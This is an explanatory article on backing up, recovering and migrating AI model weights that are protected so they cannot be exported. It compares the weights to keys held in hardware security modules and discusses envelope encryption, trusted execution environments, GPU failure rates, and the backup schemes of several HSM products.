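# Backup, disaster recovery and hardware migration of non-exportable model weights

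## What would it mean for model weights to be non-exportable?

Non-exportable model weights are AI model parameters that nobody can obtain in readable form outside approved hardware. The idea comes from cryptography, where payment networks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key internally without revealing it. Security researchers have begun to ask whether the weights of the most capable AI models could be protected similarly. The owner would still need to recover from the loss of a data centre, supply new clusters and replace ageing accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that run AI models). Each of these tasks requires a permitted way to copy the weights or the key that unlocks them, which a thief could try to exploit.

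### Keys that stay inside the device

*Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines an HSM as a physical computing device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and provides cryptographic processing. For example, when a bank's server needs a digital signature, it sends a short fingerprint of the document to the HSM, which computes the signature with the private key in its own memory. The HSM returns only the result, so the server never handles the key. The Australian government's entry of the same title lists public key infrastructure, digital identity and payment systems as common uses.

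When an administrator marks a key non-exportable, the HSM blocks every request for that key in plaintext. According to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), which examines the small HSMs built into vehicles, the key stays protected even if an attacker compromises the main processor or the operating system. An attacker who controls the server can still misuse the key by requesting signatures for as long as the access lasts, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. Similarly, if model weights were non-exportable, an attacker who gained access could query the model on its owner's machines but could not run it on any others.

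People use "non-exportable" for two different guarantees, and one product from the HSM maker Thales offers both. Thales' *Configuring the Partition for Cloning or Export of Private/Secret Keys* explains that an administrator can put a partition (a separately managed section of the device) into No Backup Mode, in which private keys can never leave that HSM. Such a key is device-bound, so it is lost if the device is destroyed. In the default setting, Cloning Mode, the HSM can copy its keys to other HSMs in the same cloning domain, a group whose members share a secret that lets them exchange keys only with one another. A key in this mode is bound to an approved set of devices and can exist on many of them, provided that each enforces the same ban on plaintext export.

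Thales recommends No Backup Mode for keys that have short lifespans and are easy to replace. The weights of a frontier model are very different from such keys, so most practical questions about sealed weights concern approved sets. Thales notes that administrators decide where keys can exist by controlling who receives the cloning domain's secret, so an approved set is only as secure as its rule for admitting new members.

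Keys can also be moved by wrapping, which means encrypting one key under another, called the wrapping key. The result is an ordinary file that anyone can store. Whether a wrapped key still counts as non-exportable depends on where the wrapping key can be used. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026) describes a vehicle network design in which the factory writes a long-term wrapping key into a write-protected slot of each HSM. Any attempt to read that slot through the management software returns an empty value. Network keys later arrive wrapped, and the HSM unwraps and stores them internally, so the plaintext never appears outside it. Manufacturers use Thales' Key Export Mode, by contrast, to generate keys in an HSM, export them in wrapped form and embed them in another product, after which the HSM deletes its copy. The wrapping is sound in both cases, but in the second the key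 ends up in hardware that may not enforce the ban on export.

### From terabytes to 32 bytes

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute every answer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) includes biases in the term and puts the storage that frontier models need in the terabytes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, gives the size of the largest models as hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters fills two terabytes.

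HSMs have no room for such a file, and they do not need any. Envelope encryption shrinks the secret to a size that an HSM can hold:

1. The owner generates a random weight key *K*. For AES-256, a standard cipher, *K* is 32 bytes long.
2. The owner encrypts the weights *W* under *K*, which gives a ciphertext *C* = Enc(*K*, *W*) of about the same size as *W*.
3. An HSM wraps *K* under a wrapping key *M* that never leaves approved hardware, which gives a small file *E* = Wrap(*M*, *K*).
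4. The owner stores *C* and *E* and erases the plaintext copies of *W* and *K*.

To recover the weights, an HSM that holds *M* unwraps *E* to get *K*, and the machine that receives *K* decrypts *C*. A thief who copies only *C* gets two terabytes of unreadable data. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, a vendor's engineering post, describes an encrypted model as inert until it reaches approved hardware, which fairly describes *C*. The owner can therefore store *C* on cheap disks in several countries.

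Custody of the weights at rest therefore reduces to custody of the weight key, which is more than sixty billion times smaller and is the kind of secret HSMs are designed to hold. HSM owners can use their existing methods for copying keys between devices for weights as well. But an owner who loses every copy of *K* has lost the model, even if copies of *C* survive.

Theft of the weight key is still harder to recover from than theft of most secrets. An organisation that suspects a key has been stolen normally replaces it, which for *K* means re-encrypting the weights under a new key. But a thief who saved the old ciphertext can still decrypt it if they later obtain the old key. *Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights into small accelerators, lists its use of one key per model load among its limitations. Its discussion of future work also covers tampering. Encryption does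 not necessarily reveal whether someone has altered the weights, and a few flipped bits can degrade a model or cause targeted errors. The paper proposes a tree of hashes (short fingerprints of each block of data) whose root stays in secure hardware, so that a mismatch halts the load. An owner who restores a model from storage outside their control would want some check of this kind.

### Where the reduction ends

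An HSM can sign a document without releasing the key because signing is a small enough computation to run inside the HSM, but running a large model takes far too much computation for that. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, inference (the computation of an output from an input) consists of operations such as matrix multiplication that need direct access to the values of the weights. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would remove this need, but they judge it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So the HSM must release *K* to the machines that run the model, which then hold the weights in plaintext. The approved hardware therefore has to include the accelerators.

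The existing tool for making weights non-exportable is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes as "a processor feature that protects a computation from the rest of the system". According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the operating system's kernel cannot read the TEE's memory, the hardware disables debugging tools inside it, and the TEE can produce an attestation. An attestation is a signed statement by the hardware of what it is and what software it runs. As the machine starts, it records a measurement of each layer of software, from the boot process up to the program that runs the model, and the hardware signs these measurements with a private key rooted in the chip. A key management service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the owner's policy. If they match, the service releases the weight key to the TEE, which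 decrypts the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests that the performance overhead is small. It puts the overhead of the encrypted link between processor and GPU below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

Every member of a cloning domain has been given a particular secret, whereas an attestation policy covers any machine that matches its description, including machines the owner has never seen, unless it also names individual devices. An approved set defined this way is easy to enlarge, which helps an owner who needs capacity quickly. Its security depends on the hardware being unable to sign a false statement.

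Non-exportability also depends on nobody physically tampering with the hardware. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that an attacker with physical access can recover plaintext weights from an accelerator's memory even with its confidential computing features switched on. The paper also offers a partial remedy, scrambling the layout of the weights in memory, so its account of the problem may be biased. But the chip makers do not dispute the gap. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks altogether. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that current devices are not physically secured against an untrusted operator. The gap may be tolerable for an owner who runs a guarded data centre, but it matters much more for weights on rented machines.

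The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets out requirements for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level in RAND's scheme, which assumes top-priority operations by the most capable states. They note that data must be unencrypted during computation, which makes the compute cores attractive targets, and they extend tamper protection to every place where plaintext exists. They also ask for a separate secure element in each accelerator to store keys beyond the host's reach. Protecting the keys does not help much if an attacker can read the weights by probing nearby memory.

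Some designs go further and tie weights to a single chip. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) proposes deriving the encryption key from random physical variations in one device. The owner sends the device a challenge, uses its response as the key and publishes the encrypted weights together with the challenge. Only the same device can reproduce that response. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) places this approach midway between TEEs and the more radical option of burning the weights into the silicon. However, device-binding protects only the copy on the device. In the RRAM scheme a server keeps the challenges and responses, so anyone who stole those records could decrypt the weights without the chip. The owner presumably also still has the original weights somewhere, and that is the copy that would need backing up.

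Under a strict reading of non-exportable, no such original would exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of models with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even the owner has no direct access to them. They also report that RAND's two highest security levels require the TEE to generate and store the key that encrypts the weights. If the key can never leave that TEE, the weights are device-bound and a hardware failure can destroy them. If the key can leave, both recovery and confidentiality depend on the rules for releasing it. They cover only inference, but warn briefly that insecure backups may defeat the confidentiality of the weights.

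### The secure weight module

The closest proposed equivalent of an HSM for weights is the secure weight module (SWM), which nobody has built. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes it as a device that stores a model's weights and performs all computation on them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. As in an HSM, the secret would stay where it is used, a property that TEEs only partly preserve.

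The proposal starts from the observation that a model's users rarely need to read its weights. RAND had likewise argued two years earlier that most uses do not require flexible read access, so a copy-resistant interface could stand between people and the weights. An SWM would enforce such an interface in hardware, with a fixed set of inference operations and no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. A TEE deployment, by contrast, relies on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if an attacker compromises it. Gekker and colleagues hope that an SWM would also be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has its claimed security properties.

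The module would hold the weights in a write-once store and keep inputs, intermediate values and outputs in a separate area of memory. Fixed pathways between the two would let the chip use the weights in calculations without copying them into the area that outputs leave from. An independent monitor would check that the chip executes only valid operations and raise a fault if it does not.

A module with no command for reading the weights cannot be the source of a backup, so the owner would need to keep the encrypted file and the weight key elsewhere, or accept an extra command that weakens the design. With a write-once store, each new version of a model would probably need new modules, unless the final design lets the owner erase a module completely and reload it.

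Several parts of the proposal are still research problems, including the interface. A model's answers carry information about its weights, and an attacker who collects enough of them can train an imitation (a technique called distillation). Possible defences include returning less detail, adding calibrated noise and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. Gekker and colleagues note that decades of cryptographic research made HSM operations provably safe, and that no comparable research exists for AI inference.

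Attestation, key management and lifecycle protocols are also open problems, and they matter most for moving weights between devices. Before loading a module, an owner needs proof that it is genuine and correctly configured. But a firmware update changes the measurements used in that proof, so a routine security patch could make a good module fail attestation. Somebody also has to generate, hold and replace the keys. In TEE systems the hardware vendor does this by default, but Gekker and colleagues think an SWM may need a different arrangement.

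They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state-level attackers would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. These estimates come from a 2023 book chapter and cover tamper resistance alone. They think the complete module is likely several years away from production readiness. The experts they consulted ranked the SWM eighth in importance among AI security priorities, but it came near the bottom of the shortlist for cost-effectiveness.

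### How far weights resemble keys

Both envelope encryption and the SWM borrow from the handling of keys, and the borrowing works better in some respects than in others.

| | Key in an HSM | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes for an AES-256 key | Terabytes, according to RAND |
| Cost of replacement | Almost nothing to generate; some work to update the systems that rely on it | Hundreds of millions of dollars to train again, according to Gekker and colleagues |
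| Can the owner revoke a stolen copy? | Often, for a signing key; no, for data already encrypted under a stolen key | No |
| Devices that need it | Usually a few HSMs | Every group of accelerators that runs the model |
| Change of form when moved | None between compatible HSMs | Often, since new accelerators may need another number format or layout |

The most serious difference is that stolen weights cannot be revoked. When a signing key leaks, its owner can tell everyone to stop trusting it, and the stolen copy loses most of its value. Stolen weights keep working. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A thief can also alter the model. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a modest number of examples removed its safeguards and left its capabilities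 intact. The owner of sealed weights therefore cannot count on repairing the damage after a leak.

Model weights, however, have to be on many more devices than a certificate authority's root key, which can stay in a few HSMs that rarely leave a vault. A commercial model has to answer requests around the clock, and every group of accelerators that serves it needs the plaintext weights in working memory. The approved set of devices is therefore large from the first day of deployment, and it changes whenever hardware fails or the owner adds capacity.

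## Why would sealed weights ever need to be copied?

The owner of a sealed model would have to make it usable on more devices in five situations: an accelerator fails, the owner loses a whole site, a new cluster opens, a new generation of chips replaces the old one, or the owner retires the model but wants to keep it. Accelerators fail many times a day in a large cluster, whereas an owner may never lose a site. In each case the encrypted file is easy to copy, but it is hard to get the weight key or the plaintext to a device that did not have it before.

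Every such copy carries a risk. *S 6.56 Data backup when using cryptographic methods*, a guidance sheet, warns that each copy of a key is "a potential weak point", though it accepts that an organisation may have reasons to store one. Advice on protecting weights can overlook the risk of having no backup. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricted access and hardware-based encryption for stored weights, but its controls for weights in deployment do not include backup. An owner who followed only that list could lose the weights to a single hardware fault.

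### Failed accelerators

During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours (Meta, 2024). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) repeats this figure and reports 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs. A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, and attributes 78% of them to hardware.

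| Cluster | Reported failures | Failures per 1,000 GPUs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 0.47 |
| 504 GPUs (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 17 in 55 days | 0.61 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 0.29, assuming eight GPUs per server |

These rates are fairly close, given that the counts may define failure differently. But clusters have grown much faster than reliability has improved. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes, and *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of roughly 30 minutes. An 18-minute interval means 80 failures a day, nearly three times what the 32,000-GPU job would suggest if failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs. The calculation below therefore uses the lower rate.

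Many of these failures leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes failures after which training can resume on the same GPUs from those that require a reset, a repair or a replacement. It cites data from 19 large jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of a 256-GPU cluster, which found that restarts could resolve 73%.

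Today's training systems routinely copy the weights to another machine when hardware becomes unusable. A spare server takes over and loads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters and of the optimizer state that training also needs. The cluster then repeats the work done since that checkpoint. Kim and colleagues measured a recovery time of 88 seconds on 64 GPUs, with checkpoints held in memory and standby servers partly prepared in advance. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, recovering GPUs fetch the checkpoint directly from other GPUs, and thousands of them may have to finish within tens of seconds.

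Salpekar and colleagues find that if every GPU has to stop while the cluster recovers, recovery at this scale takes up to 10 of every 18 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their design restarts only the affected part of the cluster, which raises that share to 80%. Getting several custodians to approve each copy would probably take longer than the interval between failures, so a fully synchronous run might never resume. Copying after a chip failure therefore has to be automatic, and every machine that might serve as a spare has to be in the approved set beforehand.

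Kim and colleagues' system, Leto, avoids some of this copying. A separate process on each server keeps the model's state in memory, so if the training process crashes, its replacement can pick up the state on the same GPU. That would suit sealed weights well, but Leto also computes redundancy data from the weights and stores it in the server's ordinary memory. The approved hardware would therefore have to include the host server as well as the GPU. If a GPU needs repair, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints.

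### What binding weights to single chips would cost

An owner could try to avoid copying by binding each chip's portion of the weights to that chip, so that no other device could ever decrypt it. Meta's failure data give a rough idea of how long such a model would last on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs:

1. With eight GPUs per server, the cluster has 12,500 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, it has about 29 interruptions a day.
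2. In Meta's breakdown, faults in the GPU itself (its memory, compute units or temperature control) caused 214 of 678 interruptions, or 32%. That makes about 9 GPU faults a day.
3. If restarts resolve between 22.7% and 73% of these, as in the two studies above, then between 2.5 and 7 GPUs a day need a reset, a repair or a replacement.

This range could be too high or too low. A chip that only needs a reset could presumably still use its key afterwards, so the true number of permanent losses is lower. But the calculation leaves out some GPU errors that Meta lists under faulty PCIe devices (components attached to the server's internal data link), and using the 18-minute estimate would nearly triple the result.

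Even the low end would ruin large training runs. These jobs often run several replicas of the model at once, each spread over thousands of GPUs. A replica of 4,000 GPUs would lose a chip every 4 to 10 days on average. The other replicas would still hold the missing portion of the weights, but they could not pass it to the replacement chip, so the damaged replica could never rejoin the job. Kim and colleagues point out that training on this scale can take weeks or months.

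A model in service would lose capacity more slowly. A one-trillion-parameter model, at two terabytes, needs at least 21 GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each, which in practice means three servers with 24 GPUs. The cluster could hold about 4,170 such groups. Each chip that failed permanently would disable its whole group, including 23 healthy GPUs, because the owner could not load its portion of the weights onto another chip. At the failure rates above, the owner would lose between 19% and 46% of the groups within a year.

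Hardware also fails often when serving models, though serving may strain it less than training does. *ReviveMoE* (2026), which covers recovery in model-serving systems, cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, and many of the failures require vendor repair. It concludes that recovery methods should not rely on the hardware returning quickly. Vendor repair also creates a problem for sealed weights, because a chip that has held them may leave the owner's premises.

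Binding weights to single chips is therefore impractical for a large model, at least without a copy elsewhere. The smallest workable approved set is probably a whole cluster with its spares, and the owner could still lose the weights if the cluster were destroyed.

### A lost site and a lost key

An owner can plan around the average failure rate of chips, but fires, floods and attacks on data centres are too rare for that. The number of copies one event could destroy matters more. Salpekar and colleagues explain that a cluster of over 100,000 GPUs has to span several buildings, and that their system places different replicas in different buildings. If one building burned down, complete copies of the weights would survive in the others. But the buildings are close together so that the network can connect them, and a flood or an attack on the area could reach them all.

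Keeping copies far apart does not protect against faults they share. Some of Meta's interruptions came from a firmware bug that switched storage drives into a read-only mode with critical errors. An owner who kept every backup on the same model of drive, or in the same model of HSM, could lose them all at once. Weights can also be corrupted. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to numerical errors on seven servers, and in one case 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped to enormous values. A backup made after such an error would include the corrupted values, so an owner needs older copies as well as recent ones.

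If an owner loses the only device that held the weight key, copies of the ciphertext cannot be decrypted. The developers of Germany's electronic health card lost a key this way in 2009, when the HSM that stored their certificate authority's root key failed. They could no longer issue new certificates or revoke old ones. In *HSM outage causes root CA key loss*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Kelm (2009) passed on the operators' defence that this was a test environment and that the loss affected only a few hundred test cards.

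In the same thread, De Weger (2009) reasoned that operators of a live system who lost the key would have to build a new certificate authority and distribute its certificate to every user, which he called "annoying and maybe costly but not a security problem". They would not need to revoke existing certificates merely because the key was gone. Revoking certificates for other reasons would be harder, and he suggested giving revocation to a separate authority with its own key so that it could continue after such a loss.

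An owner can replace a root key by telling users to trust a new one, but cannot replace a weight key this way. An owner with no other usable copy therefore has to train the model again, which Gekker and colleagues estimate would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A rough calculation supports this, since a run on 100,000 GPUs for 60 days would use 144 million GPU-hours and cost about $290 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. This leaves out salaries, data and the experiments that precede a final run, though an owner with good records would not need to repeat all the experiments. The owner would also be without the model for about two months.

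Retraining would not necessarily bring back the same model either. Kim and colleagues warn that small perturbations can silently change the result of training. To reproduce a run exactly, an owner needs the same starting point, the same data in the same order, the same random numbers and software that always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, the second run would produce different weights, and the owner would have to repeat the safety tests and could not assume that customers' applications would behave as before.

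Some organisations had already planned for the kind of loss the German project suffered. Schiller (2009), a network manager at MIT, replied in the thread that his team had generated the root key for a US university system outside any HSM and then loaded it into two of them. They also split the key into five shares, any three of which could rebuild it, and gave each share on a CD to a different person. He had learned from an earlier experience that if the only copy of a key is in an HSM, its owner depends entirely on the HSM's vendor. His arrangement would have survived the German failure, but for a time the key existed outside approved hardware, which the strict reading of non-exportable forbids.

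### New clusters and new chips

An owner decides when to open a new cluster, so it can prepare to copy weights there months ahead. Such copies are much rarer than those made after chip failures, but each one can greatly enlarge the approved set. *MCCL* (2026) describes OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta as racing to deploy single training clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. Without a copy of an existing model, the machines in such a cluster could train other models from scratch but could not serve the existing one or train it further. At the price assumed above, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for lack of weights would cost $4.8 million a day.

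Transferring weights to one new site usually creates more than one copy. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published by NIST, describes data centres with several tiers of storage, including object storage and local disks, and accelerators whose fast memory holds model parameters. It adds that these storage systems may share models with outside parties. Envelope encryption can protect the stored copies, so the owner mainly has to control which of the new accelerators receive the key.

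Refusing to copy the weights would also tie a model to its original hardware, although a new generation of chips arrives every year or two. The owner would have to keep the old hardware running while newer chips did the same work more cheaply. Spares would become scarce, and the model would be lost when the last working group of old accelerators failed. HSM owners face the same problem on a smaller scale, and even the managers of the internet's root key have had to replace the HSMs that hold it.

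New chips can be less reliable than the ones they replace. *SIGMA* (2025) reports frequent disruptions in training on newly introduced accelerators, and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 in the study had more memory. A careful owner would therefore keep the old cluster in service until the new one had proved reliable. Meanwhile, both generations would hold the weights, and a flaw in either could expose them.

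### Models kept after retirement

Some owners also have reasons to keep models that they no longer sell. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models deployed for significant internal use "moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons for reducing the harm of retirement include users' attachment to particular models, research on past models and, more speculatively, the welfare of the models themselves. With the weights preserved, the company can make a retired model available again.

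The promise does not cover models that Anthropic neither released nor used significantly, such as experimental versions, and it lapses if the company ceases to exist. It also does not oblige Anthropic to keep old models running. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 and kept it available to paying users, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit Anthropic to doing the same for every future model, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number. A preserved model may therefore be stored for years as an encrypted file without being loaded onto an accelerator.

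Anthropic describes preservation as a small and low-cost step, which is plausible for a few terabytes on ordinary storage. Sealed weights would take more work because the company may outlast any HSM or accelerator it owns today. Someone would have to repeatedly move the weight key to new hardware and check each time that it still decrypts the file, for a model that brings in no revenue. This kind of work is easy to neglect. Schiller said his team was supposed to check every few years that its CDs were still readable, and that it was probably time to do so.

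## How do HSMs back up and replace devices without exposing keys?

HSM owners have long had to replace devices while keeping the keys inside them, because an HSM often wears out before its owner can stop using its keys. ICANN (2015), which coordinates the internet's naming system, said it had to replace its HSMs after about five years of use because of their batteries and warranty. The batteries were expected to last ten years from manufacture and couldn't be replaced separately from the unit, and the manufacturer's warranty covered only the first five years of use.

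An HSM can transfer a key to its replacement only if the key leaves the old device encrypted. Products differ in what encrypts the key, which devices can decrypt it and who must approve the copy.

### Cloning between Luna HSMs

Thales' Luna HSMs normally copy keys directly from one device to another. Under the conditions in Thales' *Key Cloning*, a copy to a backup or replacement device works as follows:

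1. An administrator gives the new device's partition the same domain secret as the old one. Depending on how people log in to the HSM, the secret is either a text string or data on a physical token.
2. A Crypto Officer, the person in charge of a partition's keys, logs in to both partitions.
3. If the policies of both partitions allow cloning, the old HSM encrypts the key with a secret derived from the domain and sends it to the new one.
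4. The new HSM decrypts the key and stores it internally.

One Crypto Officer with credentials on both partitions can approve the copy, but an owner can split the credentials among several people so that a quorum must approve it.

A Luna HSM can back up its keys to a Luna Backup HSM, a small USB device. According to its security policy (Thales, 2022), the device stores keys and transfers them to and from a host HSM but offers no other cryptographic service. A thief could not sign anything with the Backup HSM itself and would first have to clone the keys into an ordinary Luna HSM, which requires the domain secret and the right credentials.

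Luna HSMs can also copy keys automatically if an owner puts several partitions into a high-availability group. The group replicates every key to all its members, and nobody has to approve each copy. Sealed weights would need similar automatic copying after chip failures. Thales warns that keys can be cloned even into a partition whose policy forbids creating keys, because cloning does not count as creation. To keep other partitions' keys out, an owner has to turn off cloning itself.

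### Why a partition cannot both clone and export

Two policies determine which of the three Luna modes a partition is in. One allows private keys to be cloned, and the other allows the HSM to wrap them into a file.

| Mode | Cloning | Wrapping to a file | Where a private key can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning Mode (default) | On | Off | Luna HSMs in the same domain |
| Key Export Mode | Off | On | Wherever someone can use the wrapping key |
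| No Backup Mode | Off | Off | Nowhere |

The HSM returns an error if an administrator tries to turn on both cloning and key export for the same partition. Thales does not give a reason, but the rule may be meant to stop a key from being exported through a second partition. Suppose partitions A and B share a domain, A allows only cloning, and B allows both. A dishonest officer could clone a key from A into B, wrap it there under a wrapping key whose value they know, and decrypt it on a laptop, all without changing A's settings. The cloning policy controls copies into a partition as well as out of it, so turning cloning off wherever export is on prevents this.

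The officer could still try cloning the key into B first and then switching B to Key Export Mode. Thales prevents this by having the HSM erase the partition's keys when the switch turns on wrapping, and no configuration can change that behaviour.

Turning cloning on is also destructive by default, which stops an administrator from taking a key out of No Backup Mode and then copying it. In this case, however, the administrator can change the default with a custom policy template when setting up the partition. Confirming that a key is device-bound therefore requires checking how the partition was set up as well as its current mode.

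A partition in Key Export Mode cannot back up private keys to a Luna Backup HSM or join a high-availability group, so the wrapped file is the only way to preserve a key.

### Three domains in one partition

A partition originally had a single cloning domain, which made some moves difficult. For example, an owner moving keys from its own HSMs to Thales' cloud service needed both ends to share that domain. Thales' *Universal Cloning* explains that firmware version 7.8.0 introduced support for up to three domains per partition. Two partitions can exchange keys if they share at least one domain, even if one uses passwords and the other uses physical tokens. An owner can also add and delete domains without endangering the keys, so it can replace domain secrets regularly.

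This flexibility makes it harder to know where a key can go. Suppose partition A has domains 1 and 2, partition B has domains 2 and 3, and partition C has only domain 3. A and C share no domain, but a key could pass from A to B and then from B to C if an officer with the right credentials made each copy. The approved set for A's keys therefore includes C. To find the whole set, an owner has to trace every such chain, including those created by administrators of other partitions. Deleting a domain stops new copies through it but does not remove existing ones.

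Adding a domain can also weaken an existing partition's protection. Thales notes that the simplest way to connect a token-based partition to a password-based one is to copy the password-based domain into the token-based partition. That partition will then also exchange keys with any Luna partition set up with the same text string, which is easier to copy unnoticed than a token in a safe. Thales warns that the string is as sensitive as a password and should not be reused as the domain's label, which is not secret. A thief who learned the string would still need a Luna HSM and Crypto Officer credentials on the partition that holds the key.

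Older backup devices can be incompatible with newer features from the same manufacturer. Thales has no plan to add the new cloning protocol to its older Luna Backup HSM G5, which relies on the earlier one. Thales's instructions for adding a domain include turning off the earlier protocol, so an owner who wants several domains may have to buy newer backup devices first.

### Encrypted files from a YubiHSM 2

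The YubiHSM 2, made by Yubico, backs up keys by wrapping them, so the owner does not need a second HSM present to make the backup. Yubico's *YubiHSM 2* explains the permissions, called capabilities, that control the process.

A key can leave the device only if it has the exportable-under-wrap capability. The wrapping key needs capabilities to export and import other keys, and its list of delegated capabilities limits what those keys may do. For example, if the list includes signing but not decryption, the device will not export a key that can do both.

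Yubico's worked example backs up an RSA key, a common type used for signing and decryption:

1. The administrator generates the RSA key inside the main device, with permission to sign, decrypt and leave under wrap. The device gives it the identifier 0x6e77.
2. The administrator asks the device for 32 random bytes and saves them on the computer in a file called wrap.key.
3. The administrator imports wrap.key into the main device as a wrapping key, with delegated capabilities that match the RSA key's permissions.
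4. The device encrypts the RSA key under the wrapping key, and the computer saves the result as key_6e77.yhw.
5. To restore the RSA key, the administrator imports wrap.key into a new device, followed by the encrypted file.

The wrapping key appears in plaintext on the computer, although the RSA key never does. The YubiHSM 2 encrypts with AES-CCM, a published method, so a thief with both the wrapped RSA key and the wrapping key could presumably recover the RSA key on an ordinary computer. The capabilities would not prevent this, since only a YubiHSM enforces them. Whether the RSA key can leave approved hardware therefore depends on how the administrator handles the 32-byte wrapping key file after step 3.

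Yubico's setup tool can split the wrapping key into shares for several custodians and set how many of them must act together to rebuild it. Software on the computer, rather than the HSM, does the splitting and rebuilding, so the computer handles the whole wrapping key when the custodians create the shares and again when they use them. Malware present on either occasion could copy the key without involving the custodians. An owner could reduce this risk by using a computer that never connects to a network.

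The exportable setting can also be on without the owner choosing it. Microsoft's certificate software does not set the Windows flag that allows export when it generates a key, but Yubico's Windows software adds exportable-under-wrap by default when it creates a root key for that software. Without this default, an organisation could discover too late that it had no way to back up its root key. But an administrator who checked only the Windows setting could wrongly conclude that the key cannot leave the device.

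### Backups that the owner never holds

CloudHSM, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents HSMs to customers in groups called clusters. AWS backs up each cluster once a day and whenever a customer adds or removes an HSM (AWS, 2020). A backup contains the cluster's keys, users and policies. AWS keeps the backup in its own storage, and customers cannot download it, according to an undated answer on the support forum AWS re:Post (*usage of private key after cluster initialization*).

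The HSM encrypts all this data before sending it out, using a different temporary key for each backup. Tutorials Dojo, a training site, adds that the HSM then encrypts the temporary key under a persistent backup key, and that only AWS-owned HSMs from the same manufacturer can restore a backup. AWS says it cannot decrypt the backups because it has no access to the key.

A new HSM must obtain the persistent key before it can read the backup. According to the forum answer, customers do not need to supply their cluster's private key for a restore, and backups restore only to authentic HSMs in the customer's own account. This suggests that eligible HSMs already contain a secret that lets them recover the persistent key. If the manufacturer installed part of that secret, that would explain the restriction to one manufacturer, but the cause could also be simpler, such as incompatible formats. Either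 way, the customer has to trust that nobody can extract the secret or use it to make a fake device look authentic.

To prepare for the loss of a whole region, a customer copies a backup to another region and creates a new cluster from it. AWS describes the new cluster as a clone, with the users and keys the original had at the time of the backup. An administrator of the customer's cloud account can do this without logging in to an HSM. Using the keys still requires an HSM user's password, so an attacker who controls only the cloud account can clone the cluster but not use its keys. AWS blocks backup copies between its ordinary regions and separate systems such as its US government, Chinese and European sovereign clouds.

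If the customer creates a new key in the first cluster after the copy, someone has to replicate it to the second. The HSM encrypts the key for this transfer under a masking key, a cluster-specific secret used only to synchronise keys between HSMs. The masking key cannot be exported, but a backup carries it into any cluster created from that backup. An independently created cluster has a different masking key and could not decrypt the replicated key, so non-exportable keys can synchronise only between cloned clusters.

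The masking key works much like a Luna cloning domain, except that the customer never sees the secret and cannot add it to an existing cluster. A customer who builds a second cluster from scratch and later wants to synchronise non-exportable keys between the two has to recreate the second from a backup of the first.

Frequent automatic backups make keys harder to delete. AWS advises customers to delete an unwanted key from the HSM and then delete all backups, since restoring an old backup would bring the key back. Old backups also preserve old users and passwords, so a former employee whose account no longer works on the live cluster might be able to log in to a cluster restored from one. Since November 2020, AWS has let customers set how long backups are kept before it deletes them automatically, and Tutorials Dojo gives the default as 90 days.

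### When the manufacturer leaves the market

Owners can't clone keys to a new HSM if they can no longer buy a compatible device. This happened to the managers of the internet's root key, who publish an unusual amount about their procedures.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers, all of which ultimately depend on the root key signing key (KSK). ICANN (2026) explains that the KSK is used to verify that DNS responses are legitimate and unmodified. The private half of the KSK stays in HSMs. Resolvers, the systems that look up names for users, use the public half to check signatures.

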